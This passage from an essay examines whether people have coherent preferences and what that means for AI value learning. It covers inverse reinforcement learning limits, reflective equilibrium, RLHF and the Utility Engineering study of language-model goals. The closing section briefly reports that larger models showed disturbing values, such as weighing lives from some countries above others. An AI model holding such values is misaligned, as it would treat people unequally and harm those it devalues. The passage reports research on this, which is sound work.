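A second reader replied that economists still talk about dollars, even though they don't consider dollars a basic part of reality. The first reader agreed that this works for a reductionist, but had understood Alexander to be arguing for elimination. A third made fun of Alexander's remark that eliminativists "want to prove" something about human beings, writing that surely he meant they take actions which tend to result in proving it.

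The joke resembles an old philosophical objection, that eliminativists refute themselves because they must believe there are no beliefs. Churchland answers it with a parody in a 1981 article. Someone denies that living things contain a vital spirit, and a critic replies that a speaker without vital spirit would be dead, so the denial would mean nothing. The critic has assumed the theory under dispute. This seems a fair answer to the charge of self-refutation, but it doesn't explain how to talk about rationality without beliefs and desires.

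Alexander came closest to an answer under *Tendencies in reflective equilibrium*, where he was replying to a different question and said only that he was unsure whether beliefs exist. His account of Bob does suggest how a restatement might begin. Being rational could mean bringing one's tendencies into line with those one endorses most strongly, including the tendency toward consistency. But endorsing something sounds much like believing or wanting it, so he would have to explain that in terms of tendencies too.

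### A hidden utility function

One of the readers who discussed Connect Four noted that a single move might reveal a player's goal if we could also inspect the reasons behind it. For human beings that means looking at the brain. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute where Yudkowsky worked, tried this in *The Human’s Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)* (2012). He relied on a chapter by the neuroscientist Peter Dayan, which describes three systems that each assign values to a person's options:

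- **The model-based system** learns how the world works, imagines where different actions would lead and picks the best.
- **The model-free system** remembers how well each action has turned out before and repeats what worked. It doesn't represent the outcome itself.
- **The Pavlovian system** approaches things that are attractive by nature and withdraws from things that are unpleasant.

Suppose an animal has learned to press a lever for cheese, and then somebody poisons the cheese. The model-based system can work out that pressing the lever is no longer worthwhile. The model-free system has stored a high value for pressing but nothing about cheese, so it goes on favoring the lever. The Pavlovian system can make animals keep approaching food even when experimenters have arranged for the food to move away as they approach and come closer as they retreat.

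In Alexander's terms, the model-free and Pavlovian systems are behavior-executors, and the model-based system is something like a utility-maximizer. Dayan writes that even if all three shared one utility function, they could lead to quite different choices. Inconsistent behavior therefore wouldn't show that a person has no utility function. Muehlhauser thought that, on reflection, he might accept the model-based system's preferences as his real values and reject the other two as approximations that take little computation, which could make CEV easier.

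Yudkowsky was suspicious of such a convenient answer. He expected someone to point out, too late, that love and friendship had come from the two systems Muehlhauser wanted to reject. A commenter had a similar worry about fun, much of which may come from instinct rather than planning. Another asked where the model-based system gets its ultimate goals. This matters because a system that can plan how to reach a goal still needs a goal. Muehlhauser cautioned that nobody knew how the three systems combine, or whether the model-based one uses anything like a coherent utility function.

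Later readers doubted that the systems are so distinct. A plan can include a step the planner doesn't understand but that worked last time. One kind of system can also conflict with itself, as when a dog that has learned to fear wet tile sees a steak on it.

In a comment that appears to be his, Alexander welcomed the theory because he had already distinguished "model-free tendencies based on conditioning" from "model-based goals" without having read the neuroscience. So he seems to have been willing to describe some human motivation as goals. But after reading as much of the chapter as he could find online, he thought its evidence for the three systems was mainly behavioral, and he asked whether brain studies showed them separately. Muehlhauser replied that there was some evidence of that and linked to the full text.

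### Value in the brain

In 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad published recordings from single neurons in monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, made while the monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices. The choices showed how much of one juice a monkey valued as highly as a given amount of the other. Some neurons fired in proportion to the value of one of the offers, and others in proportion to the value of whatever the monkey chose. Their firing didn't depend on which side of the screen an offer was on. This is close to what Alexander said people lack, a number in the head that goes with an outcome.

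Firing that rises with value could still reflect something that usually accompanies value, such as attention. In 2020, Padoa-Schioppa, Sébastien Ballesta and colleagues reported stimulating the region electrically. A weak current raised the apparent value of an offer and shifted the monkeys' choices toward it, while a strong current made their choices more erratic. The region therefore seems to affect choices.

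Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued against this interpretation in 2021, in "The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex (or anywhere else in the brain)". They proposed that animals might learn directly what to do in each situation, and that brains don't by default score each option on a common scale and compare the scores. A monkey that enjoyed choosing grape juice would become more likely to choose it again, without storing a value for grape juice. That would make the monkey a behavior-executor in nearly Alexander's sense.

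The stimulation results count against this view but may not refute it, since the current might have strengthened a tendency to choose one juice rather than raised its value. Even if Padoa-Schioppa is right, a value for juice within one session is very different from a stable value for staying alive that a person uses both in a fire and when thinking about old age.

### How consistent are people's choices?

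We can test how closely people's choices fit some utility function, whatever the brain does to produce them. Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman did this in "Who Is (More) Rational?" (2014), with 1,182 adults from a panel representing the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each person chose 25 times how to divide money between two accounts. Only one account would pay out, with equal chances for each, and the exchange rate between the accounts changed from round to round.

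An invented example shows how such choices can conflict. In one round, a woman can have up to €100 in the red account, up to €50 in the blue, or a mix in which each extra euro of blue costs two of red. She picks €20 red and €40 blue. In another round the rates are reversed, and she picks €40 red and €20 blue. The second mix would have used only 80% of her budget in the first round, since €40 plus twice €20 is €80, and the first mix would have used only 80% in the second. So in each round she turned down the mix she chose in the other, even though it would have left her with money to spare. No utility function that assigns a higher number to more money can fit both choices.

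Choi and colleagues scored consistency from 0 to 1 by how far they would have to shrink people's budgets to remove all such conflicts. Someone with no conflicts would score 1, and the woman would score 0.8. The average was 0.881, well above the average for simulated people who chose at random. People who scored one standard deviation higher tended to have 15% to 19% more household wealth, even compared with people of similar income and education.

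So most people's choices came fairly close to fitting a utility function, at least when every question had the same format. The experiment didn't test changes in wording, which altered people's choices in the disease problem. A high score also doesn't show that anyone was pursuing a goal. A person who put everything in the red account in all 25 rounds, even when the blue account offered twice as much, would score a perfect 1.

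## What an AI could learn about human values if Alexander is right

### "Which you?"

In the comments on *Secrets of the eliminati*, Alexander defended eliminativism on the grounds that philosophy often makes progress by closing off blind alleys. Designing a Friendly AI to find out people's preferences and act on them might be one of those blind alleys.

Tim Freeman, another reader, thought the plan was still possible. He granted that "human preferences" is an imperfect abstraction, but said that "my left hand" is one too. Blood flows in and out of the hand, flakes of skin fall off it, and nobody has defined exactly where it ends, but an AI could still use the concept. People talk and reason usefully about preferences, and Freeman saw no reason an AI couldn't do the same.

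A reader with the username Vaniver replied that an AI told to do what Vaniver wants would have to ask, "which you?" Vaniver enjoys food, dislikes exercise and likes the social rewards of being attractive, and didn't think any of these was the real Vaniver. The comparison with a hand is weaker here because people who disagree about where a hand ends will still point to roughly the same place, while an AI would have to do opposite things to satisfy a wish to eat and a wish to be thin.

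Freeman replied that the AI needn't understand Vaniver better than Vaniver does. It could invent a drug that lets people eat a lot and stay thin, explain the consequences and offer it. Vaniver thought a new option could itself cause a conflict. Someone who refused an offer of direct, artificial pleasure on principle might then struggle with temptation and wish the AI had never made the offer.

Vaniver also wondered whether wants arise in response to stimuli rather than existing in advance. Suppose an AI asks Alice and Bob how to divide a cookie, and Alice decides that it is hers and threatens a tantrum. If the AI instead tells each of them separately that it is baking a cookie just for them, and asks what they would like in it, both are pleased and neither notices getting only half the dough. This is close to Alexander's idea of tendencies triggered by situations. If it is right, an AI partly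 determines which wants it will find by choosing what to ask. Freeman held that an AI can't do what people want without modeling them as wanting something, and he invited better alternatives.

### Why the simplest goal isn't enough

Suppose people do have goals, and an AI tries to find them by watching what people do. It could try the simplest goals first, as a reader proposed for Connect Four. Another reader noticed that the final positions would show that four in a row ends the game, but not whether the player who gets it wins or loses. We would normally assume that the players want to win and know how to.

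Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), showed how much depends on assumptions like this. In their terms, a person's policy is what they do in every possible situation. A reward function gives each action in each situation a number for how much the person values it. The planner is whatever turns the reward function into the policy, including the person's skills, biases and mistakes. An AI can observe the policy, but it has to infer the reward function and the planner together.

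Alexander's example of eating dinner at six every day shows the difficulty. At least three combinations of planner and reward fit it perfectly:

| Fit | Reward for eating at six | Reward for waiting | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect planner | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest reward |
| Perverse planner | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest reward |
| No reward | 0 | 0 | Eats at six whatever the rewards are |

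At other hours the first two rows swap their numbers, so waiting earns the 1 or the −1. All three fits predict every dinner correctly, but an AI would act differently depending on which one it believed. If it believed the first, it would have dinner ready at six. If it believed the second, it would try to keep the man from eating then. If it believed the third, it would have no reason to do either. The first fit describes a utility-maximizer, and the third describes what Alexander calls a behavior-executor. The AI can't tell which fit is right by watching the man eat unless it makes some further assumption.

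The result has two parts. First, for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy. This is easy to prove because a planner can ignore the reward. It holds even if the AI already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observations wouldn't help.

The second part is about simplicity, which Mindermann and Armstrong measure by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. They prove that the three fits in the table are each at most a small constant longer than the shortest possible description. You can calculate the man's policy from any description that fits his behavior by running the planner on the reward, so the policy can't need a much longer program than the simplest description does. Once you have the policy, each of the three fits takes only a little more code, such as "reward whatever the policy does"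 or "take the highest reward". Likewise, any sensible account of what a person wants has an opposite of about the same length, in which every reward changes sign and the planner changes it back. The proof assumes a programming language in which such basic operations are short, and someone could invent a language in which it fails.

Mindermann and Armstrong argue, but don't prove, that a description most people would find reasonable is longer than the three fits. It would have to include the exact size of each bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and the order of survey questions can change what they say they value.

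This result limits what an AI can learn from behavior alone, but it doesn't show that people lack preferences. Even if a man had a complete utility function stored in his brain, his behavior would also fit the opposite function combined with a planner that works against it. Alexander's claim therefore needs other evidence.

### Adding assumptions

A designer can escape the problem only by adding assumptions that observation can't supply, about what people are likely to value or what counts as roughly rational behavior. Mindermann and Armstrong call these normative assumptions. People evidently share some of them, since they often agree about what someone else wanted and whether he pursued it foolishly.

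A common assumption is that people usually pick the better option and make random mistakes. *A brief tutorial on preferences in AI*, a LessWrong post, describes two algorithms from 2004 that treat inconsistent choices as random deviations from an underlying "true" utility function. This assumption rules out the perverse planner but handles systematic biases badly. Bob gave the same two inconsistent prison sentences each time, so asking him again would only make the AI more confident that he meant both.

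Rohin Shah and colleagues tested with simulated people whether an AI could learn the biases too, in "On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference" (2019). They still had to start with some assumption, such as that people plan nearly optimally. Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but they gained much less accuracy this way than they lost by replacing an exact planner with one that could learn. In "Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification" (2024), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate concluded from a mathematical analysis that a very small error in the assumed planner can cause a very large error in the inferred reward.

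Armstrong later proposed a way to build a utility function from conflicting preferences. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), people would supply the assumptions and the method, and the AI would do most of the inferring. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* explains that he starts from "partial preferences", simple judgments that A is better than B, each tied to how the person pictured the situation at the time. The AI would sort these by level, with preferences about preferences higher up, and combine them from the top down.

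Bob's two sentences would go near the bottom, and his wish to treat rich and poor fairly would go higher. This ordering is fairly close to Alexander's account of how Bob changed his mind. It also suggests that an AI could do something useful without first finding a true preference. However, the designers would have to choose the rules for combining the pieces, and different rules could produce different utility functions.

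### Asking a smarter version of yourself

Some readers thought that inferring values from behavior was the wrong approach. In a comment on *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, Wei Dai imagined a robot that does have a utility function, but a crude one. It represents the world as a flat grid of colored cells and assigns negative utility to blue ones. Since the world isn't a grid, it's unclear what this robot wants.

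The user steven0461 asked why anyone should care what the robot really wants, since the robot doesn't. Humans do care what they really want, he argued, because they have something the robot lacks, and you can ask them. If his picture of the world turned out to be badly wrong, he would say that he had some guesses about what he wanted but would like to defer to a smarter version of himself. He understood extrapolation as asking a system you trust what you want, and he saw no reason why CEV should involve studying people's behavior. Another commenter said that our values come from being philosophers rather than from pursuing goals.

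This fits Alexander's argument fairly well, because it doesn't require a hidden utility function behind everyday behavior. But a reader imagined a robot that answers the question with a thoughtful speech about deferring to a wiser version of itself, then goes back to shooting blue things. The speech might be just another behavior, with no influence on the others. Humans differ from that robot to the extent that their reflections change what they do or what they would choose to become, as in Alexander's test of whether someone would press a button to remove an urge.

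There is also more than one way to make someone smarter, and the resulting versions of that person might disagree. The AI could average their answers, but somebody would have to decide which versions to include. One reader worried that a system we could trust with that decision would already have solved the problem CEV was meant to solve.

### Does reflection settle anything?

Alexander's substitute for a preference was a tendency "currently in reflective equilibrium". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* entry describes the philosopher John Rawls's method, in which people start with moral judgments made in suitable conditions, then look for general principles that might accommodate them. The word "currently" matters because philosophers usually use "equilibrium" to mean a state of agreement that a new argument could upset, while Yudkowsky and many others on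 LessWrong used it to mean the final state a person would reach after considering every relevant argument.

An AI that used the passing state would know what Bob endorses today but would have to check again after his next conversation. CEV needs something closer to the final state, and nobody has shown that each person has exactly one. Someone might reach different conclusions by hearing the same arguments in a different order, or might go back and forth forever.

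In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) built a computer model of people who reflect separately and then compare results. Each case is a string of yes-or-no features, such as YYYN. A person's rule consists of a central case and a tolerance, so a rule centered on YYYY with a tolerance of one feature also covers YYYN, YYNY, YNYY and NYYY. The person sorts the cases one at a time, accepting those the rule covers and rejecting the others. The person also has intuitions about some cases. If an intuition conflicts with the rule, the person can change the rule's center or its tolerance, drop the intuition, or postpone the case.

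Baumgaertner and Lassiter designed the model so that every individual reaches an equilibrium. Nobody reverses an earlier verdict, and a postponed case loses its intuition when it comes up again. The design did not determine whether groups would agree. Ten people who began with different rules ended, on average, with close to ten different equilibria. Starting from the same rule helped, but they still diverged, and more so when more of the cases came with intuitions, because each conflict gave them another chance to diverge. Two people in Bob's position could also diverge, one by lowering the homeless thief's sentence and the other by deciding that poor people deserve longer ones.

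The groups did well only when their members started with the same rule, handled conflicts the same way, ranked features the same way, had the same number of intuitions, and considered the cases in the same order. Baumgaertner and Lassiter think real people are unlikely to meet these conditions.

The people in the model never talk to each other, which probably makes agreement harder. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that these people would converge faster if they did. Yudkowsky describes CEV as what people would want if they "had grown up farther together", which allows for some of that influence. But CEV acts only on shared wishes, so if the model is roughly right, the danger may be that people agree on too little for CEV to act on.

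Alexander came back to a related problem in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018). People with strong arms tend to have strong grips, but the person with the strongest arm usually doesn't have the strongest grip. Similarly, different ideas of what is good can agree about ordinary life but disagree completely about extreme cases. Feeding a hungry child is good whether you care about pleasure, people getting what they want or obeying God. Turning all the matter in the universe into nervous tissue that feels euphoria would be good only if you care about pleasure, and perhaps only on some versions of that view.

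Alexander compared moral systems to train lines that share a stretch of track before going to opposite ends of the map. Our moral intuitions come from the shared stretch, so we can't use them to work out which line we have been on. He thought there might be no way to extend these intuitions that keeps everything we mean by morality. For an AI, this problem is more worrying than vagueness about where a hand ends, because a very powerful AI could take people far beyond the situations in which they formed their tendencies. Freeman's argument is therefore more convincing for an AI with a limited task, such as making dinner, than for one that redesigns the world.

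### Preferences in today's AI training

Value learning is now part of ordinary practice. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers from a language model and say which is better. A second program learns to score answers so that its scores match these choices, and the developers then train the model to earn high scores. Human preferences are both what the method tries to model and what supplies its data, as Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains. If the two answers have scores *a* and *b*, the usual formula for the chance that someone prefers the first is

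1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. This again assumes that people make random mistakes around a fixed scale of value.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticize the idea behind such methods, that preferences adequately represent human values. One objection is that some values may have no common scale. Suppose a woman can't choose between a job she would love and living near her parents. If she valued the two equally, an extra $100 a year would make her take the job. It probably wouldn't, yet neither option seems better to her, and no utility function can represent that. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather have AI systems follow standards that suit their social roles, such as that of an assistant, with the people affected negotiating those standards. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li,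 2026) also questions whether aligning a machine with preferences thereby aligns it with values.

Asking people for their preferences can also change what they say. In "Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF" (2025), Stephane Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed that training people, showing them extra information or changing the question could bring their stated preferences closer to the pattern that a learning algorithm assumed. They describe this as changing how people express an underlying reward, not the reward itself. Alexander would presumably doubt that people always have an underlying reward to express, especially about prison sentences.

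Stuart Russell, one of the best-known defenders of preference learning, thinks that uncertainty explains many such cases. His example in *Human Compatible* (2019) is durian, a fruit that some people love and others can't stand. Someone who has never tried it can't say whether they would prefer it to another food, but they may still have a preference that they will discover by tasting it. Russell wants AI systems to remain uncertain about what people prefer, so that they have a reason to ask and to accept correction. This approach works well for durian but less well for the disease problem, where people already know all the facts.

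Defenders can also point out that the method works. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained on human feedback to those of an ordinary model more than 100 times its size. The people who supplied the comparisons agreed only about 73% of the time. So an AI can become much more helpful by learning from preferences that are inconsistent or differ between people, as Freeman's comparison with a hand would lead us to expect. This doesn't show that maximizing the same scores without limit would be safe.

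### The AI's own goals

Alexander's utility-maximizing AI has its goals written into the program. The behavior of today's leading models comes instead from billions of numbers adjusted in training, so people now argue about whether the models have goals as well. In "Utility Engineering" (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues gave language models many choices between pairs of outcomes and found that a utility function fitted the choices of larger models better. Some of the values were disturbing, such as valuing the lives of people from some countries more than others. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who are more skeptical of such measurements, found in "Randomness, Not Representation" (2025) that the preferences models express can change considerably with the format of the question. Mazeika and colleagues had asked each question with the options in both orders and averaged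 the answers, which removes the effect of order but not the other effects of format.
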